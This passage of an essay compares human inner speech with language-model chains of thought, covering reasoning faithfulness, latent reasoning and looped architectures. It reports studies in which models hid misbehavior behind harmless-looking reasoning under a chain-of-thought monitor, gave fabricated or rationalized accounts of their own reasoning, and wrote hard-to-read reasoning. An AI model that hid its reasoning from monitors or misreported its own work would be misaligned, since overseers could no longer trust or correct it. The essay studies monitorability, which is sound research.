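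Writing out their reasoning helped some models because it made them rely less on a crude rule that the lower shape in a picture is the closer one. InternVL3-8B gained about five points this way on scenes designed to make that rule useless.

The models and the witnesses to the filmed bank robbery both lose information by putting a scene into words. But the witnesses had only their memory of the robber, while the models had the picture available throughout. Zhang could also recover the correct order of the shapes from a model's internal states while it was writing the wrong one, yet the model's answer followed what it had written. Nobody can make the same check on a witness, so it is unclear how far the cause is the same.

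Stronger models seem to avoid this problem. None of the six leading commercial models that Zhang tested became less accurate when it reasoned. When the swapped picture contradicted their correct description, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered according to the picture, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 answered according to their text. Zhang had turned off reasoning in the last three, whereas at least Claude and GPT-6 reasoned again before answering, which may explain the difference.

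Better accuracy weakens the readability claim. For each of seven smaller models, the answer agreed with the model's description of the shapes at least three-quarters of the time, so someone reading the description could usually predict the answer. With Claude Opus 5.5, the reader would also need the reasoning that came after the description.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) took models that produce both pictures and text and trained them to draw the faces of invented people from their names. The portraits had the right eye color, hair and accessories, but when asked to describe the same people in words, the models did little better than guessing. Similarly, the witnesses could recognize a face much better than they could describe it.

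### Taking the words away

To block a person's inner speech, experimenters have to occupy it with another task. They can ask a model to answer immediately, but reasoning models sometimes ignore that instruction and reason anyway, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the most recent measurement of how much a model can do without written reasoning. It rates each question by how long people take to answer it, and finds the length at which a model is right half the time. For GPT-5.5 that is about three minutes, and the figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019. On software tasks where models may reason in writing, the equivalent figure has doubled about every six months. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes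 most of the progress since then to written reasoning. The comparison is rough, because software projects and short questions are different kinds of work. Some of the questions also test factual recall, which a model can do quickly without reasoning.

Researchers can observe some of this unwritten reasoning. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes studies of how models answer questions such as what the capital is of the country where a certain painter was born. The model's early layers work out the country, and later layers use it to find the capital. Sometimes the model works out the country too late, with too few layers left to find the capital. In one study, researchers corrected many such errors by feeding the late result back into earlier layers. A model can therefore hold an intermediate result without writing it down, but it can use that result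 only in the layers that remain.

Another test gives a model meaningless filler, which adds tokens but nothing to read. In a 2024 study by Jacob Pfau and colleagues, models trained to use filler solved problems with a row of dots that they couldn't solve without it. The dots let a model do more computation in parallel but can't carry a result from one forward pass to the next, so they should help with problems that split into parallel parts but not with long chains of steps. Filler is therefore a poor counterpart to having people repeat "the", which interferes with their inner speech without giving them any extra capacity.

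A model's written steps seem to work as running notes. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B see only the question and the most recent part of their own reasoning, less than a tenth of its usual length. The models kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy on school math problems, 80% on competition math and 65% on graduate-level science questions. The latest steps evidently contained most of what the models needed from the earlier ones, just as a running total lets a shopper forget the individual prices.

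Nadgir and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations in different styles. When it restated the current equation after every operation ("current equation is 2*x = 20"), it was more accurate and needed fewer training examples, but it tended to carry mistakes in the restated equations into later steps. When it listed the operations without restating the equation, it did no better than a model that gave the answer immediately.

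The closest similarity in cause between people and models is that both need somewhere to store a result they will use later, but this does not show that either must reason in words. According to Pan and colleagues, written reasoning helps models mostly with math and symbolic logic. Blocking inner speech also hurts people's counting and arithmetic, but Kean and colleagues found in brain scans that people's language network was almost no more active on harder logic problems than on easier ones.

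### What the written reasoning leaves out

People often fail to mention what influenced them, as when most of Maier's participants left out the hint that had helped them. Researchers test models the same way, by adding a hint to a question, checking that it changes the answer, and seeing whether the chain of thought mentions it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans, using their own test, found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained to reason at length, 7%. R1's two figures show how much the result depends on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava's warning that such tests can make chains of thought look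 less faithful than they are.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one in which shoppers preferred the stockings on the far right. The researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position on a new question where it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that didn't mention the position.

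The shoppers and the models behaved alike, but probably for different reasons. On Ericsson and Simon's account, people can't report a cause that never entered working memory. A hint in a prompt, by contrast, is available to every forward pass, so the model can use it without copying it into its reasoning, just as someone with a phone number on a card can dial it without saying it aloud. The argument about layers applies only to results that a model has to work out and then use again, so it doesn't imply that a chain of thought will list everything that affected the answer.

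This also limits what the hint experiments can show about harder tasks, since taking an answer from the prompt requires almost no reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept that on complex tasks the written steps can be part of the computation that produces the answer, which makes them more likely to reflect it. They think researchers should measure this task by task and not treat a chain of thought as an explanation without testing it.

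Models' accounts of their own reasoning are sometimes wrong rather than incomplete. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it got a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation using an intermediate value, 0.8, that it had chosen to reach 4. In another example, it added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup, matching a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a rough total. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

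The model's account of how it adds is the closest match to Nisbett and Wilson's findings. People asked afterwards for their reasons tend to give ones that are generally considered plausible, and the model gave the standard account of addition. The cause may also be similar, if the model learned to describe addition from texts about how people add but learned to add in some other way.

Barez and colleagues also mention a neurological parallel with language models, though they call the comparison speculative. In some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, the half that controls speech makes up reasons for actions that the other half began.

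A model can also correct itself without saying so. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues documented cases such as one in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. Similarly, Belinda had no sense of changing her mind when she thought of Burger King and suggested KFC. Someone relying on the earlier words alone would have expected the model to use 16 and Belinda to suggest Burger King.

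People tend to fall silent or speak in fragments when a problem takes all their attention, but language models don't. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared 630 remarks that ten students made while thinking aloud over chemistry problems with what GPT-4.1 wrote when told to continue as the student. Where one student said only "Two atoms," GPT-4.1 wrote that it would lay things out step by step, then solved the whole problem.

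GPT-4.1's remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. Giving the model more information about the problem made its remarks even more coherent. The model also overestimated the students, who got about 36% of the steps right. Its average prediction was 69%, or 83% with the additional information. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, gave similar results.

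Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from experts' polished solutions and lack the limits on memory and attention that make people hesitate, but they didn't test either explanation. GPT-4.1 was imitating someone else, so the study provides little evidence about how models write when they reason for themselves. It does show that a model can write plausible thinking aloud without the gaps that psychologists use to see where a person got stuck.

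### Shorter chains and private words

People shorten what they write or say for themselves. Werner and Kaplan saw this in private notes, and Dansereau saw it in mental arithmetic. Chains of thought can change in a similar way during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

In 2025, DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, without first giving it examples of readable reasoning. The model's chains of thought mixed languages and were hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research published the same year, OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in unusual ways that made parts of its reasoning hard to follow.

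The length of reasoning chains varies widely between developers. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that openly available models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as commercial ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are also openly available, but their chains were extremely short. Nous Research thinks commercial developers shorten chains to save money.

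Many chains of thought could be shorter without losing accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, by stopping them at different points in their reasoning and asking for an answer. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked. The models don't need this later text as a memory store to reach their answers, so developers could train much of it away without making the models worse.

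A person's shorthand and a model's terse chain of thought look alike but have different causes. People leave things out because they expect to remember them and because speaking and writing take time. A model leaves things out because training favored shorter text or didn't penalize it. Either can still be hard for an outside reader to understand. A person's private note depends on memories the reader doesn't have, and a model could come to use a word in a sense that it acquired in training and nobody else knows.

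Reports can also change when someone is judging them. Russo and colleagues suspected that people chose better between gambles because they had a listener. For a model, the pressure comes from training. Barez and colleagues describe work by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor's judgment of its chain of thought. The model learned to write reasoning that looked harmless while still misbehaving.

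The people in Russo's experiment apparently thought more carefully because they had an audience, while in Baker's experiment only the text improved, not the behavior. Barez and colleagues hold models to a higher standard than people, partly because people don't normally go through training that separates what they say from what they think. They also do so because researchers are free to look inside a model to check its account, which they can't freely do with a person.

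Training doesn't always make a model's written reasoning less informative. In Chua and Evans's test, R1 mentioned hints far more often than DeepSeek-V3, and the main difference between the two is R1's training in reasoning. Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues tried to directly train models to give more faithful reasoning, with only partial success. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not reflect how they had reached the answer.

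## How far a brain and a language model are alike in needing words

People and language models both do better on long problems when they can keep notes. We can infer what models need from what people need only if both keep notes for the same reason. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a LessWrong post, lists human thinking as an argument both for and against the transition, and treats the comparison as weak evidence either way. The two arguments from human thinking are easier to test when written out as premises and a conclusion.

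### The argument that words are a by-product

1. Some people reason well with little or no inner speech.
2. They get much the same results as people who think in words, and it would be surprising if the two groups used completely different mental mechanisms. So words are probably a by-product of thinking, even in people who have them.
3. If people don't need words to reason, capable machines don't need them either.
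4. So capable AI can be expected to do without readable reasoning.

The first premise, that people can reason without words, is true of some kinds of reasoning. Two men with severe aphasia found number rules about as well as healthy people, and chess players chose moves as well as usual while repeating a word. The premise is less certain as a claim about particular people, because nobody has shown that anyone lacks inner speech altogether.

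The second premise conflicts with evidence from the mental abacus. Children who calculate by picturing beads and adults who count in words both get exact answers, but by different means. Some people with little inner speech kept track of a task with their fingers, which suggests that words are one tool among several and that people who lack this tool use another. The post also cites a 2015 study by Langland-Hassan's group that found no link between impaired inner speech and attention or executive function, but notes that it included only 11 patients.

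The third premise assumes that the machine has somewhere else to keep its results. A brain does, but a standard transformer mostly doesn't.

### The argument that words are an advantage

1. Most people can't help thinking in words, and they often find it useful to write their thoughts down.
2. People probably rely on words because words help. One way they might help is that they are discrete symbols, which resist error.
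3. A machine that reasons in many steps has to deal with errors too, so words should help it as well.
4. So capable AI can be expected to go on reasoning in words.

The first premise overstates how much people think in words, since beeper studies found inner speech in only about a quarter of sampled moments. People do write things down, but on hard problems they use digits, equations and diagrams as well as words.

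The second premise is right that symbols can keep small errors from building up. Suppose someone keeps a quantity in mind as a vague impression, and each step of a calculation shifts it at random by about 1%. After 100 steps, it will typically be off by about 10%. If they round to the nearest whole number after every step, any slip smaller than half a unit disappears before the next step. This fits the counting experiments, in which people who held spools of thread in mind as loose groups made larger errors on larger sets. But beads on an imagined abacus are discrete too, so words aren't the only way to get this advantage. Rounding also has a drawback, because a slip larger than half a unit produces a wrong whole number that every later step uses.

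The third premise is reasonable, but a machine could learn its own discrete codes that nobody else can read. The post argues more narrowly that a model which had to learn such codes anyway would gain less by giving up text.

The post adds that people would lose far more often at a game of deception if their opponents could read their inner monologue. That is probably true, and it supports the readability claim. But reading someone's inner monologue wouldn't always work, since anyone listening to Belinda's thoughts would have expected Burger King.

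### Where a wordless result can go

Both arguments depend on what a thinker can do with a result that it hasn't put into words. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind, 2026) describes human thinking as a state that the brain keeps updating. In its formula, s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), each state depends on the previous state and the latest input, neither of which has to be in words. For a child using a mental abacus, the state is the picture of the beads and the input is the next number. The brain can keep updating the state because it is recurrent, meaning that its activity loops back and the output of one moment feeds into the next.

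A standard transformer has no such loop. Each time it updates a state within its layers, the new version must be in a higher layer than the old one, so the number of layers limits the number of updates. Mozer and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem with a story in which Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A 2025 Gemini model gave advice on footwear for a river bank, but when asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that he very likely would.

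Other researchers had looked inside a smaller model, Gemma 2, for the cause of such mistakes. The early layers didn't resolve the meaning of "bank", and only deeper layers identified it as a river bank. If the meaning is resolved in the sixth layer, the first five can't use it when they process the next words, and they may fall back on the usual link between banks and cash machines. Newer models rarely make this mistake. A person who has understood the story doesn't need to keep silently repeating "river bank" to avoid the mistake.

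Another test is to ask a model to think of a number from 1 to 100 and let someone guess it. A fast version of Gemini 3 said its number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, then higher than 70. It had never chosen a number and was making up each reply. A version that reasons in writing chose 42 and wrote it down. It still replied "lower" when the user guessed 42, which shows that a written note helps only if the model uses it.

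Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for small inferences that people make automatically, like working out the meaning of "bank". They want models that carry such conclusions in their internal state.

People's internal state is also limited. The abacus users could manage only three or four columns, and most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. But these limits have a different cause than a transformer's.

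| | Human brain | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a wordless result | It can feed into the next step | It can feed into the next step only while layers remain |
| How much stays available | A few items, for seconds | All the text in the context |
| What usually ends a long chain of steps | Forgetting | Running out of layers |
| What writing adds | Permanence | A route from the top layer back to the bottom |

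A person writes down a running total mostly so as not to forget it. A model has an excellent memory for what is already in its text, but it writes down a total because its lower layers can't use it otherwise. So a person with a better memory would need less paper, while a model that can read more text at once would still need to write out its steps. More layers would help it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, by the same LessWrong author, mentions an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing, though the author isn't very confident in the exact figure.

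A model may have something like a mental workspace within a single forward pass. According to *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026), Anthropic reported in July 2026 that patterns in part of Claude's internal computation, which it calls the J-space, are analogous to a prominent theory of conscious thought. Even if the analogy is good, the final contents of such a workspace would still have to go through the text.

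### How much fits through a word

A token can also carry far less information than the internal state that produces it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The internal state consists of thousands of numbers. If there are 5,000 of them at 16 bits each, the state can hold up to 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* compares the information lost in producing a token to the definition a photograph loses when digitized.

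People's output also carries little information per second. In 2019, the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech put the rate for human behavior in general at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. The speech estimate is higher partly because Coupé's team measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before it, not from the whole sentence. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

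By this measure, a model's text can carry more information per second than human speech. A model that writes 50 tokens a second could convey at most 830 bits per second, although ordinary prose uses only a fraction of that. Both people and models have narrow outputs, but a model is unusual in having to pass results to itself through that output. When a person speaks slowly, the state behind the words stays in their brain and is available for the next thought. Langtree (2026), in *Neuralese Recurrence*, makes a related comparison with people who communicate through assistive devices or brain-computer interfaces, whose minds are far more capable than their output channels suggest.

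The gap between 16.6 and 80,000 bits may overstate the limits of a token, because the larger number is how much the state could hold, and nobody knows how much of that matters for the next step. Many intermediate results are small enough to fit in one token. A running total below 1,000, for example, takes fewer than 10 bits. Attention can also pass on results from lower layers, so only those from the highest layers have to go through a token.

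The information lost by putting a result into words matters more when the result is something like a face or the layout of a scene, which words capture badly. The loss may also matter when a model is unsure, because a token commits the model to one choice, while an internal state can keep several possibilities open. Shibo Hao, who built a model that reasons without tokens, told Quanta Magazine that this lets it "maintain these uncertainties" until it answers.

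### Why the notes are in English

People can read a model's notes mostly because models first learn to write by imitating people, not because of the shortage of layers. The computer scientist Luke Zettlemoyer told Quanta Magazine that models can learn any pattern of reasoning that exists in text, which keeps their reasoning human-like. He thinks reasoning without words might open up many possibilities that turn out not to help.

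People mostly write for others. A textbook author spells out steps that readers would otherwise miss, while people's notes to themselves are often too short for anyone else to follow. A model trained on textbooks and worked solutions picks up the explicit style. If it had learned from transcripts of people's inner speech, it might write more tersely, like the man at the bus stop who thinks only "Coming".

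Models would write readable reasoning even if people never reasoned in words. Even if Fedorenko and colleagues are right that people use language mainly to communicate, people would still have written textbooks for that purpose, and a model that learned from them would still write out its steps in English. This is a less secure reason to expect readable reasoning than the shortage of layers, because further training can change what a model has learned.

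Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that people should be able to understand a model's intermediate text if developers trained it directly to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers, with little training pressure toward anything else. Rewarding correct answers adds other pressure, because it favors whatever text helps the model get the answer. In March 2026, they judged that this reward training still shaped the chain of thought less than the original training on human text did, but that this might change if developers scaled up the reward training a lot.

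Korbak and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models rewarded only for outcomes drifted away from legible English. They also note that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to write answers that people like can indirectly change its written reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning.

OpenAI tries not to grade its models' reasoning, so that they have no incentive to hide anything in it. Even so, Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely less and less on reading that reasoning. The text reveals less because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise, and because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki's group also found, in its study of monitorability, that better training on text has left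 models with less need to write out their reasoning. This didn't require a new architecture.

### Models that pass numbers back to themselves

A new architecture could have a much larger effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared how opaque serial depth grows in different designs. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations with nothing readable along the way. In this table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values per token and N the number of latent steps.

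| Design | What a person can read | How opaque depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Every token | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that carries a state from token to token | Every token | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds the top layer's numbers back to the bottom | The question and the answer | N × L(log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | Questions and answers | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

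The third row makes a large difference to the limit. For the largest Gemma 3 model, 1,000 consecutive latent steps would raise it from 11,662 operations to about 11.7 million. The higher figure holds only if nobody can decode the steps, and that assumption may turn out to be wrong.

Researchers have built models that can reason without writing out each step in words, though most are small. Hao and colleagues at Meta modified GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to feed its final internal state back in as input. On one logic test, their model, Coconut, matched a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, with both scoring 98.8%, and used about a tenth as many tokens. On another test, which required choosing among many options, Coconut scored 97% and the GPT-2 that reasoned in writing scored 77.5%. But on elementary math problems, Coconut scored only 34%, compared with 43% for the other model.

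Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland took a different approach with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. It can repeat the middle four layers as many times as needed before it produces a token. With 25 repeats, it works like a model with 104 layers. It solved about 28% of a set of elementary math problems, against 4% for an ordinary model twice its size. The group hadn't trained Huginn to spend longer on any kind of problem, but Huginn made about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high school math.

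Until recently, latent reasoning fell behind written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters, and the gap widened as models grew. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) closed the gap at three billion parameters in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. Their model, LOTUS, processes several blocks of latent steps at once and refines them over repeated passes. This makes the thinking phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster than writing the reasoning out.

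People can also read much of what LOTUS is doing. When Fan and colleagues converted its internal numbers into words, they recovered the correct reasoning steps and sometimes other valid ones. This is encouraging, but it follows from the training, which required each latent position to predict the matching token of a written solution. Rewarding a model only for right answers would not push its hidden steps to stay close to English in this way.

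As of late 2026, the design closest to wide use is the looped transformer, which OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses. *13 Arguments* gave the cost of training recurrent models as one reason for developers to stay with text. A transformer can process every position in a training text at once, but not if it has to carry a state from each token to the next. Looping within a token avoids this problem. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) notes that small looped models solved puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, and that looped designs have begun to scale to general language models.

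Looping a transformer's layers doesn't give it memory like a brain's. Mozer and colleagues point out that the state still moves to higher layers as the text goes on, so looping only postpones the point at which the model runs out of depth. Raschka adds that a looped model may need fewer written reasoning steps, but so may a larger model.

Accounts differ on how much computation looped models save. Kahn mentions studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power. In Raschka's example, running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers once, but needs less memory for the weights.

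Looped models have used fewer loops as they have grown. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Huginn trained with an average of 32 loops, ByteDance's Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest openly described looped model at 20 billion parameters, uses two. The figures come from a research summary that the author had an AI model write, mostly without reading the papers. The author guesses that OpenAI's Astra uses three or four.

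That would leave Astra well short of latent reasoning, but two worries remain. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asks whether OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, reports that the computational complexity experts he consulted think a limit on hidden depth helps only if it is very low. If they are right, a model could go on writing English and still do much of its reasoning internally.

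### Whether the words do the work

Some people on LessWrong hold that even the most verbal thinkers do the hard part of thinking without words. On this view, the inner monologue is a compressed translation of an underlying stream of abstract thought, and in both people and language models, the process that chooses the next word does the hard part. Others reply that thinking might consist almost entirely of reading what has been produced so far and adding the next item, in which case the words matter even if the process that picks them is wordless.

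The first view fits much of the human evidence, including the quiet language network, but it is only half right about models. A forward pass produces each token without involving words, but the next pass has to start from the text, so the text can't be only a translation of thinking done elsewhere. In Zhang's experiments, smaller models followed their own written description of a picture even when the picture contradicted it. If people's inner monologue comes after the thought, a person could lose it and still reach the conclusion, but a model that lost its text would lose every result that only the upper layers had worked out.

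The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives language a larger role in the draft paper *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, which treats inner speech as a coordinator that directs attention, keeps plans stable and lets different mental abilities work together. Small children learning to tie their shoes, for instance, can keep the steps in order with a rhyme about rabbit ears. Buckner proposes that a language model could do the same job as part of a larger system, and doesn't consider it a complete mind.

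In a Google robot called Inner Monologue, separate components described the scene, planned the next action and checked whether it had worked, all by adding English sentences to a shared text. When a block was too heavy to lift, the language model generated a suggestion to look for a lighter one. In another system, Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 generated several partial solutions and evaluated which to pursue. It solved 74% of problems in the Game of 24, against 7.3% for GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt.

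These examples show that words are a convenient way to connect parts that work differently, and that English also lets people join in. They don't show that the parts need English, because engineers chose it. Buckner's human evidence is mixed. Later studies weakened one part of it, the experiments in the small room with one colored wall, but the evidence that inner speech plays a role in switching between tasks has held up better. If Buckner is right, someone reading the shared text would see the messages the parts exchanged but little of how each part reached its conclusion.

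Liu and Wang (2026) draw the closest parallel between brains and language models in *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*. They hold that inner speech has "irreplaceable importance" in rational thinking, and that slow, deliberate reasoning relies on language areas in the left side of the brain. They regard a model's written steps as an engineered version of the same process. The interference experiments support part of this, since blocking inner speech makes people worse at keeping track of what to do next.

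"Irreplaceable" is too strong, though. The men with aphasia had lost much of the left-hemisphere language network and could still find rules. Liu and Wang themselves say that inner speech overloads people when reasoning gets complicated, and that people then turn to writing or flowcharts. A flowchart can do some of what they attribute to inner speech, and it records most of its information in boxes and arrows.
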